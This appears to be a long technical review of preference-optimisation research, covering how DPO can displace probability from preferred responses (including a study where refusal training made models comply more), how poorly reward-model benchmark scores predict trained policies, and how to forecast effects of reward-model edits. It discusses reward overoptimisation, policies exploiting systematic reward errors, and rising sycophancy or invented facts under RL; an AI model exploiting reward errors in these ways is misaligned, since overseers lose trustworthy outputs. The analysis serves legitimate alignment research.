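One-word answers show why it can go to the opposite of what the developer wants. A language model turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding. Every word in its vocabulary has a vector of its own, the unembedding, and a word's score is the inner product of the two. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives the probabilities. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction

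unembedding of "No" − unembedding of "Never".

Whatever the two words have in common cancels out, and the remainder may point towards a word with a different meaning.

In an invented example, each vector is a single number, −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training moves the hidden embedding upwards. Each unit of movement lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and the score of "No" by 1, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

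| Distance moved | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Log-probability margin of "No" over "Never" | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 1.67 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 65.3% | 4.5% | 30.2% | 2.67 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 22.5% | 0.6% | 76.9% | 3.67 | 0.598 |

The margin and the loss improve in every row, and the model ends up answering "Yes". The example changes only the hidden embedding, while real training also adjusts the unembeddings, which pushes the preferred word's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that with one prompt and one-word answers, this probability never falls if the hidden embedding stays fixed.

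They also ran this experiment on real models. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement. After brief supervised fine-tuning, they trained on a single prompt for 100 steps with "No" preferred to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% during training. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average, and it was among the three tokens that gained the most in all eight runs with a stable loss. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no", which is harmless. In Gemma-2B, "No" dropped from 65% to 44% at one stage but finished far above its starting level. Displacement can therefore be temporary, and any damage may depend on when training stops. Nobody knows whether the refusal runs would have recovered with more than 12 updates.

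### Scoring pairs before training

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that a developer can compute before the run. Let S₁ be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the starting model produces along the preferred response, and S₂ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

CHES = S₁·S₂ − S₁·S₁.

A higher score means the model's representations of the two responses are more similar, and the theory then predicts a larger drop in the probability of the preferred response. Scoring a dataset takes one pass through the model and no training.

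To test the CHES score, they used it to rank the pairs in two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They took groups of 512 pairs from the bottom, the top and three points in between, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement, for every model. The preferred responses lost probability in the high-scoring groups and gained it in the low-scoring ones. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only the final hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

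Length may account for some of this success. The score sums hidden embeddings over each response, and nearly all hidden embeddings in these models point in broadly similar directions, so the score tends to be high when the rejected response is longer. The comparison did not test length difference alone as a predictor, so it does not show how much the embeddings add beyond length. For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging the embeddings over each response instead of summing them.

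The score predicts how far the preferred response's probability will fall, but not which responses will become more likely. A developer still has to work out whether those are likely to be harmless paraphrases or something worse, which Razin and colleagues say is difficult in general. The theory also covers only the direction of change at a given moment in training, not over a whole run.

For refusals, counting the pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals would have worked almost as well as computing CHES scores. These matching pairs tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each, and training on either kind of matching pair alone lowered refusals about as much as training on the full dataset did. The judge had already labelled every response, so a count would have shown that matching pairs made up most of the data. CHES is more useful for data without such labels.

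### Which measurements gave warning

Razin and colleagues compared the failed run with three alternatives. The first added an SFT term to the loss, so that training rewarded the probability of the preferred response as well as the margin. The second used "gold" pairs, each with one refusal and one non-refusal, written by a variety of models and labelled by people. The third kept the original loss but trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores.

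| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred responses, Gemma | Same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the SFT term |

Neither the loss nor the margin that determines it revealed the failure. Razin and colleagues had chosen the largest learning rate at which the loss ended lower than it began, so the failed run was certain to look successful by that measure.

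The log-probability of the preferred responses fell in both the failed run and the filtered run, even though filtering increased refusals more than the SFT term did. A fall of 27.7 nats means that a typical preferred response became about a trillion times less likely. Refusals can still become more common because the log-probability measures only one exact wording, and a model can refuse in many ways. A developer who rejected every run with falling log-probabilities would have discarded a good model.

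Only measuring refusals directly distinguished the failed run from the other three. This check would have added little work, since testing the finished model on the held-out prompts takes about 65 responses and 65 judgements, while building the training set took about 740 of each.

The filtering result is promising, but the comparison does not include a run on a random 5% of the data, which would show whether the choice of pairs mattered or only the shorter training. Five percent is about 18 pairs, less than one batch, so if the filtered run also made a single pass, it consisted of one update instead of 12. A shorter run might do less harm whichever pairs it uses. However, pairs with two non-refusals made up less than 30% of the data, or at most four updates, and training on them still lowered refusals.

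The CHES score put the pairs in a useful order for filtering, but Razin and colleagues also had to train models and measure refusals to choose the cutoff. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, and refusals fell when more remained.

### Decline within the first pass through the data

DPO can also pass its best point early on ordinary tasks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compares DPO with the related methods IPO, which uses a squared loss, and SLiC, which stops rewarding a pair once its margin is large enough. The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. With a small β, most runs' win rates peaked after about 25% of the data, then fell as KL continued to grow. The smallest model declined almost immediately, and IPO was less prone to the problem.

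For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the ranking accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who chose the version with the lowest loss would often have chosen one whose win rate had already peaked. Testing win rates only at the end of the first pass would also have missed the peak.

The experiments also compared win rates with the fall in likelihood of preferred responses on held-out data. As the likelihood fell, the win rate first rose and then declined. Some fall seems to be a normal part of improvement, and there is a simple reason for it. Suppose the preferred responses resemble samples from the starting policy π₀, as they do when SFT used the same responses. The average change in their log-probability is then

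E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))] ≈ −KL(π₀‖π),

so any movement away from π₀ lowers the average.

This probably explains some of the pattern in the refusal experiment. The model had written the preferred responses itself, so they were close to samples from π₀, and their likelihood fell in both the failed run and the filtered one. The gold responses came from other models, so their likelihood had more room to rise. The interpretation of a fall in likelihood therefore depends on where the responses came from.

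### When DPO and RLHF have the same solution

DPO is meant to reach the same optimum as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a separate reward model. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF optimum minimises the expected DPO loss, but so do many other policies, because the loss only constrains responses that appear in the data. The two methods have the same solution only if the comparisons cover every response the policy could give.

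*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives a small example of how much freedom this leaves. A prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons of the first and second responses, with opposite preferences. If the starting policy gives these two responses equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever their probabilities stay equal. Each could have 50%, or each could have almost none, with the rest on the third response, which is in neither comparison. In the refusal experiment, compliant answers were likewise missing from the comparisons for most prompts. An RL run samples from the policy as it changes, so it would have generated some compliant answers, and a sound reward model would have scored them low.

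Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed version of the RLHF objective that penalises moving away from π₀ only for the responses in the data. Suppose some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in it, which is likely when the data contain two responses per prompt. Every optimum of the flawed objective then cuts the probability of each response in the data to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting value, so even perfect optimisation can produce displacement.

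The number comes from the shape of the penalty. If t is a response's new probability divided by its old one, the KL penalty uses the function t·log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e. Pipano and colleagues replace it with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, where the probability has not changed. They show that preventing displacement requires a minimum at 1 or above, but they do not prove that such a minimum is enough. In tests of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries and general chat, but not refusals, they report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance.

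Another condition concerns the starting policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if, for every pair with y₁ preferred to y₂,

log[π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] > −[r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.5, the right-hand side is −5. If the rejected response's log-probability under the starting policy is more than 5 nats above the preferred response's, the rejected response is still more likely at the RLHF optimum, because the KL penalty outweighs the reward. DPO can also lower the loss on such a pair while the rejected response remains more likely, because the loss measures only how much the gap between the two log-probabilities has improved from the starting policy.

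The RLHF optimum also ranks the pair wrongly, and Kim and colleagues' proof of a shared optimum does not need the condition, so calling this a failure of equivalence seems too strong. The inequality is better understood as a test of whether that shared optimum agrees with the labels. A developer can compute the left-hand side before training but can only estimate the reward gap. The condition also doesn't explain the lost refusals. Razin and colleagues found that the preferred responses were often still more likely than the rejected ones after displacement, so the coverage problem is a better explanation.

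### When displacement does harm

Displacement is hard to predict from the first few updates. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the preferred response became more probable. A step on a whole dataset made many preferred responses less probable. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses, which cause an update for one to affect others. Razin and colleagues saw preferred responses become less probable even when training on a single prompt, but over 100 steps. The two findings are compatible because a preferred answer's probability can rise at first and fall later, as it did for "No" in OLMo.

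Whether displacement does harm depends largely on how many acceptable answers a prompt has. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and the probability a preferred response loses can easily move to wrong ones. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless for open-ended requests, which have many good answers, because DPO has a good record of improving general instruction following. Refusals do not fit this division well, since a model can word a refusal in many ways, yet the probability moved to compliance.

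The "squeezing effect" is one explanation of where the probability goes. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises it as DPO lowering the probability of almost every response except the one the model was already most confident in. If so, samples from the starting model could show which responses are likely to gain probability. For the refusal models, though, about three quarters or more of those samples would have been refusals, so this check would have wrongly suggested that training would make refusals more likely.

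Developers have several ways to limit displacement. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes methods that add a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely, and notes that Llama's developers added a term that directly rewards the likelihood of that response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found little of this decline in runs with an SFT term, but did not test the same runs without one. Preventing displacement doesn't guarantee a better model. The survey cites evidence that raising likelihoods can worsen performance, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons.

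Changing the data avoids some of these difficulties, but the right change depends on the task. Kim and colleagues recommend running DPO in rounds, sampling new responses from the latest model each time, so that the comparisons cover more of what the model now produces. This could make the data worse when the goal is to train refusals. If a model refuses 95% of the time on average, two independent responses to the same prompt will both be refusals at least 90% of the time. Each round that increased refusals would therefore produce more pairs of the kind that caused the failure, unless the developer filtered them out or added compliant responses from another model for comparison.

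## Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

Many developers use a published reward model instead of training their own, and usually choose it by its ranking accuracy on a public benchmark. This takes far less compute than training a policy against every candidate. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), testing a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model took about eight minutes, while each RL run took two days on 16 GPUs. Choosing by benchmark score only works if the reward models with the best scores also produce the best policies.

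### How well scores predict the trained policy

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this with human votes. They used each of nine popular reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, keeping everything else the same. The language model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The response with the highest reward became the preferred one, and a response from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, and collected 12,190 votes on these and three existing models.

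Frick and colleagues compared the votes with 12 metrics across 12 domains. The best predictor was ranking accuracy on 16,038 pairs that Arena users had labelled, and they report an overall correlation of 0.77 with the policies' ratings. Metrics that measured whether a reward model ranked 20 well-known language models correctly had almost no correlation with the ratings. Scores on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with them.

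With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Picking the best of many metrics after seeing the votes also makes the result look stronger than it is. In the published figures, removing just the top reward model lowers the correlation between the ratings and average accuracy on questions with verifiable answers from about 0.6 to about 0.3. The test pairs, most of the training prompts and the votes all came from Chatbot Arena, which should raise the benchmark's correlation with the ratings. But Frick and colleagues deliberately chose strong reward models that would be hard to tell apart, which tends to lower a correlation.

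The choice of reward model did matter. The best policy gained 38 rating points over the starting model, enough to win about 55% of comparisons with it. Four of the nine policies ended slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. One of these four was trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters. Another was trained with a 20-billion-parameter reward model, while the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family produced the third-best policy.

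A synthetic experiment allows more comparisons. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on copies of the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels in each copy. They optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each model, using best-of-n and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RL method, with no KL penalty. Each reward model then served as the gold reward for the other nine, giving 90 pairs of proxy and gold reward. They measured the outcome as the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy, divided by the gain from optimising the gold reward itself, so a ratio of 0.75 means that optimising the proxy produced three quarters as much gain.

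Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but policies from reward models with similar accuracy could still differ widely. Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate proxy reward model and took the reciprocal of its policy's rank. This averaged 0.52 under PPO, close to the 0.5 that always getting the second-best policy would give.

Even these figures probably overstate accuracy. Reversing labels at random produces reward models that differ mainly in how noisy they are, while published reward models also differ in their systematic errors. The 90 combinations also come from only ten trained policies, so they are not 90 independent observations.

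### Good at choosing, poor at training

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the only correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of their chosen responses on seven standard tests.

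They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO and measured its average score on nine tasks. Before this training, its average was 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with preference data from the PPO prompt collection | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, with preference data from other prompts only | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
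| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with flipped preference labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

A developer who chose the reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, would have gained 0.4 points from training. The best policy gained 6.6 points and was trained with a reward model that scored 55.5. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results, calculated from the published scores, is 0.72. Without the three reward models with flipped labels, it is −0.72. The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points in benchmark score but by only 1.2 points in PPO results.

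Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results in the third row to lineage, meaning that the reward model and the policy came from differently trained models. These models, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, start from the same base model and differ only in their later training. The experiment included no policy and reward model from unrelated families, because PPO is hard to run when the two split text into tokens differently.

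It is unclear why the mismatch does so much damage. The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among the starting policy's own responses, so the reason is not simply that they ranked those responses badly. A decline late in training is also an unlikely explanation, since Malik and colleagues report the best saved version from each set of runs. They tried a second KL coefficient and found the same gap.

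In Frick and colleagues' experiments, a reward model's lineage did not determine how much it improved the policy. A reward model from the unrelated InternLM family produced the third-best policy, while one built on Llama 3.1 produced no measurable gain for a Llama 3.1 policy. Frick and colleagues used DPO, so their reward models only scored responses from the starting policy. In PPO, a reward model has to score new responses from the policy as training changes it.

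Switching to another benchmark would not have helped. For these 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2, the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two test sets of Frick and colleagues all correlated with one another at 0.89 or more, and the Llama-based reward models scored high on all five.

### Responses the policy no longer gives

A benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of responses, but training changes which responses the reward model has to judge. In the earlier three-response example, this change alone cut accuracy from 96% to 11%. A developer can instead test on responses from the policy they plan to train, but those responses represent only the start of the run. When Wen and colleagues tried this, the correlation for PPO rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.65, while the correlation for best-of-n fell from 0.75 to 0.64.

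The quality of the test responses mattered more than which model wrote them. For PPO, accuracy best predicted results when measured on pairs with a very good preferred response and a middling rejected one. During RL, the policy soon writes mostly decent responses, so the reward model has to distinguish decent responses from excellent ones. For best-of-n, which changes the output less, pairs of middling and poor responses were more useful. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 for most metrics.

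Matching the subject of the prompts helped only for best-of-n. Reward model accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, but at only 0.15 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that prompts on different subjects influence one another during PPO training.

Accuracy would be enough if the proxy were simply the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, because it would then determine s, the fixed share of any proxy gain that also appears in the gold reward. Wen and colleagues relate s to accuracy numerically, but their integral has a short exact form:

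accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π.

An accuracy of 75% means s = 0.5, so half of the proxy gain is real. At 90% accuracy, s is also about 0.9.

Their best-of-n results include clear exceptions to this relationship. With one reward model as gold, the gold reward hardly fell as optimisation increased. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first group. Accuracy counts random and systematic mistakes equally, but a policy can learn to exploit only the systematic ones.

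### How far apart the scores lie

Accuracy also ignores how far apart two scores are. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give common responses almost the same score, which leaves the policy little to learn from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this spread by reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the policy's responses to one prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent responses.

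In an invented example, a policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and their true qualities are 0, 0.8 and 1.

| | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | | |
| Reward model 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.01 |
| Reward model 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

If each response has its own adjustable parameter and training follows the exact gradient, true quality initially rises at a rate of

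Σ π(y)² · [r(y) − average r] · [q(y) − average q],

where q is true quality. This is 0.0021 for the first reward model and 0.098 for the second, so the less accurate one improves the policy about 47 times as fast. The first barely separates A from B, which make up 99% of the responses, and C is too rare to contribute much. With enough training the first would win, because it leads to C, while the second leads to B.

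Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts and the starting policy's responses. A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result covers any language model that produces text token by token, and it holds for the true reward as well as the proxy. For the simpler kind of policy in the example, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Both proofs assume exact gradients and very small training steps.

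They report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. In some cases, training on a proxy with higher variance produced a better policy than training on the gold reward. This advantage depends on how long training lasts, because a proxy that raises quality quickly can still limit it to a lower maximum.

A reward model's reward variance depends on the policy, so no benchmark can report a single value for it. The same reward model may give one policy's responses widely different scores and another's nearly the same score. A developer can estimate the variance before a run by sampling several responses to each training prompt and scoring them. The scores first need a common scale, since multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. Low variance could be one reason the Llama-based reward models trained the Tulu policy so poorly, but Malik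 and colleagues did not measure it.

### Errors that slow a run and errors that speed it up

Some wrong scores matter much more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort them by their effect on how quickly the true reward rises. They analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt, in which each response has a fixed list of features and training adjusts the weights on them. If no two responses share features, the logit of a response y, the number that determines its probability, changes at a rate of

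π(y) · [r(y) − V],

where V is the policy's current average proxy reward. A response gains when its reward is above average, and common responses move faster than rare ones.

This can cause training to stall on a mediocre response. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 20%, and the rest have −1. The average reward is −0.62. The mediocre response's logit initially grows at a rate of 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times faster than the best response's rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. As the policy concentrates on the mediocre response, the average reward approaches 0.8 and learning nearly stops. If a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response is above average, so the policy moves directly towards it.

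| Effect | Error in the proxy | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: the policy can settle on a bad response | A bad response scores higher than the best one | None on its starting probability |
| Harmful: the policy can stall on a bad response | A bad response scores above the starting average but below the best response | The bad response starts out more likely than the best one |
| Benign | A response gets a wrong score that is below the starting average | It is not the best response, and no high-scoring response closely resembles it |
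| Benign | A rare response gets a wrong score | Its starting probability is very low for the length of the run |
| Beneficial: the policy reaches the best response sooner | A mediocre response, truly above the starting average, gets a low score | It starts out more likely than the best response |

Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by a beneficial error can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough. The proof assumes that responses share no features and that every other response is truly below average. When the mediocre and best responses have similar features, learning one can help the model learn the other, and training may no longer get stuck on the mediocre one.

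The claim about rare responses is consistent with the three-response example, where a bad response with a probability of only 1% ruined the policy, because the example describes the optimum and Shang and colleagues describe a run of limited length. In their guarantee, the permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially with training time. With features and reward errors of size 1, keeping the policy within 1% of its correct path for one unit of time requires a starting probability below about one in a million. Rare errors can therefore matter in long runs. They also matter in best-of-n with a large n, which can find a rare response without learning it first.

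Real models can get stuck in this way. Shang and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts that each contained two instructions. The model received either half the reward for each instruction it followed or a reward only when it followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, half rewards could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. They also found cases where half rewards worked and the stricter reward failed, so a difference in starting difficulty isn't enough to tell which reward is better.

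To apply the theory to benchmarks, they propose harm-aware accuracy, which counts a pair as correct if

r(rejected) < max{r(preferred), V₀},

where V₀ is the average proxy reward of the starting policy's responses to that prompt. If V₀ is 0.5, the preferred response scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3, the ranking is wrong but the pair counts as correct, because neither response is likely to gain probability. With several rejected responses, the highest-scoring one has to pass. A weighted version also gives more weight to pairs that the starting policy is likely to produce.

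This rule can miss serious errors. If the preferred response is the best one available but the reward model scores it below average, training will push the policy away from it. The metric cannot detect this because a preference label shows only which response is better, not how good it is.

To test the metrics, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models, three times each, and measured the gain in a gold reward given by another reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with this gain than ordinary accuracy, and using it to choose a reward model usually gave a gain closer to the best possible. Weighting by probability did not help consistently. The advantage of harm-aware accuracy also appeared with other prompts, with another gold reward and with a GPT model as judge.

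Every version of accuracy had a correlation below 0.4 in the main experiment, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.8. The consistent direction across language models and settings is better evidence for the metric than any one of these correlations. The metric improves modestly on a weak predictor, but it requires sampling from the starting policy.

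### What a low error can guarantee

Better metrics still have a theoretical limit. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) examines when a reward model's low average error on its training distribution guarantees low regret, meaning that the resulting policy earns nearly as much true reward as the best possible one. The guarantee holds only if the error is below a threshold that depends on the distribution, and that threshold can be impossibly low.

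The case of a single prompt shows why. Suppose that the true and learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, that their average absolute difference on the data is δ, and that every possible response has a probability of at least m in the data. Then the learned reward's errors on the truly best response and on the highest-scoring one add up to at most δ/m. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring response therefore has a regret of at most δ/m.

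For text, m is tiny. If the tokens in a 100-token response have an average log-probability of −1, the response has a probability of e^(−100), or about 10^(−43). No measurable error is small enough to make δ/m useful. A terrible response with a probability below δ could receive the highest score without pushing the average error above δ.

With a KL penalty, the guarantee no longer depends on the probability of the rarest response, provided the data come from the starting policy. The optimal policy then gives each response at most e^(1/β) times its starting probability. The average error on the trained policy's responses is therefore at most e^(1/β)·δ, and the policy falls short of the best penalised objective by at most twice that. With β = 1, an error of 0.01 can grow to at most 0.027. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. A penalty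 strong enough to give a useful guarantee also limits how much training can raise the probability of any good response. Fluri and colleagues find that the mismatch between error and regret can persist under regularisation.

These results concern the worst reward model that fits the measured error. They show that a good test score doesn't guarantee a good training outcome, but most reward models are not the worst case, so test scores could still be a useful guide on average.

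### What benchmark scores are still good for

The evidence for this defence depends heavily on which reward models a study compares.

| Study | Reward models | Policies trained | Outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 strong published ones | 9, with DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 with different amounts of label noise | 10, with PPO | Share of the possible gold gain | 0.61 |
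| Malik and colleagues | 17, including 3 with flipped labels | 17, with PPO | Average score on nine tasks | 0.72, or −0.72 without those 3 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 with a wide range of benchmark scores | 52 combinations, with RL | Gain in gold reward | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

Benchmarks help to identify very bad reward models. Training with a reward model that scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2 cut the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0, and an eight-minute test would have prevented that run. Benchmarks are also a good guide for best-of-n sampling, where the reward model only has to choose among responses from an unchanged policy. The correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-n performance, across 113 reward models, is the strongest result in this literature.

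Benchmark scores are much less useful for choosing among reward models that are all reasonably good, which is the choice most developers face. The votes that Frick and colleagues collected are the best evidence that accuracy can help with this choice, but they cover nine DPO runs whose prompts closely matched the benchmark. The two larger sets of RL runs without deliberately flipped labels suggest a weak or negative relationship between accuracy and the outcome of training.

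Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the top reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of using the published reward model directly. Their results support matching the lineage more than they support copying the recipe. When they trained Tulu-based reward models on the preference data mixture behind their highest benchmark scores, PPO results ranged from 59.8 to 60.4. A simpler mixture with lower benchmark scores gave 59.5 to 60.7.

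A sensible approach is therefore to use the benchmark to discard the weakest candidates, then train small policies against two or three of the rest and compare those policies by a gold reward or human votes. However, all four studies measured average quality, which can hide an increase in sycophancy or invented facts. Comparing how candidate reward models score the current policy's responses can give some warning of such changes.

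## Forecasting the effect of a changed reward model

Developers often change a reward model after starting to train against it, for example by adding a length penalty, retraining on more preference data or switching to a newer model. They usually learn the effect only by running RL again. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effect using only responses from the current policy and the scores that the old and new reward models gave those responses. They fixed their main forecasts before the training runs, which is a stricter test than fitting a formula to finished runs. The experiments reuse the policies, proxy reward model and gold reward from *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, which four of the five authors had also written.

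### The covariance predictor

Suppose a developer replaces the reward r_old with r_new and wants to know how some feature f of the responses will change, such as the number of headers. An idealised RL step of size η multiplies each response's probability by exp(η·r(y)) and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. When η is small, the multiplier after rescaling is about 1 + η·[r(y) − average r], so the average of f changes by

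η·E[ f(y)·(r(y) − average r) ] = η·Cov(f, r).

With the old reward, the same step would have changed it by η·Cov(f, r_old). The edit accounts for the difference, η·Cov(f, Δr), where Δr = r_new − r_old. Adding up many steps and averaging over prompts gives the covariance predictor:

effect of the edit on f ≈ κ · average over prompts of Cov(f, Δr).

Early in a run, κ is roughly the step size times the number of steps. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective it is 1/β, provided the edit is small. It is positive in both cases, so the covariance alone gives the direction of the change.

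The covariance has to be computed across responses to the same prompt, because RL compares those responses with each other. For example, a new reward model might score every answer to a coding question higher than the old one did, and those answers might have many headers. Headers would then be correlated with score changes across the whole dataset, even though adding headers would not raise the policy's reward.

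In an invented example, the current policy gives four equally likely responses to a prompt.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Change in score | −0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The average number of headers is 6 and the average change in score is 0.01. The average product of the two is (0 + 0 + 0.08 + 0.60)/4 = 0.17, so the covariance is 0.17 − 6 × 0.01 = 0.11. Because the covariance is positive, the policy should end up writing more headers than it would have under the old reward model.

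The size of the change depends on κ. For headers, Wang and colleagues later fitted a κ of 47 after 200 training steps, which would give 47 × 0.11, or about 5, more headers. Applying the exact exponential weights to these four responses gives 4.6. At the theoretical optimum for β = 0.005, κ would be 200 and the formula would forecast 22 more headers, although no response has more than 12. The exact weights give 6. The formula fails for large changes because it is a first-order approximation.

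If a response either has a behaviour or lacks it, and the behaviour's current rate is p, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the average Δr of responses with the behaviour minus the average Δr of those without it. Shapira and colleagues independently derived the same result for sycophancy. They also proved that the exact change at the optimum is Cov(f, exp(r/β))/Z. Because of the exponential, a few very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change when β is small. In their experiments with several models and datasets, the reward gap predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell.

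A covariance is also a fairer check than the earlier comparison, because it compares invented details with everything else the policy writes, not just with honest uncertainty. The earlier comparison was misleading for the Llama proxy. A covariance might still have missed the fall in invention, because a policy that invents details 95% of the time gives few other answers to compare.

### Planting known changes in a reward model

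To test the predictor, Wang and colleagues needed edits of known size. They chose four features that a program can find and delete: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. They defined a feature's effect as the average drop in score when they deleted it and left every other character unchanged.

The researchers changed how much the reward model rewards a feature, such as headers, by changing its training labels. Suppose the original proxy scores a response 1 point above the same response without its headers. A neutral label gives the original response a σ(1) = 73% chance of winning. To raise the reward for headers by 4 points, the researchers changed the label to σ(5), or 99%. They also trained a placebo reward model on the same pairs with neutral labels, to exclude any effect of retraining itself from the comparison.

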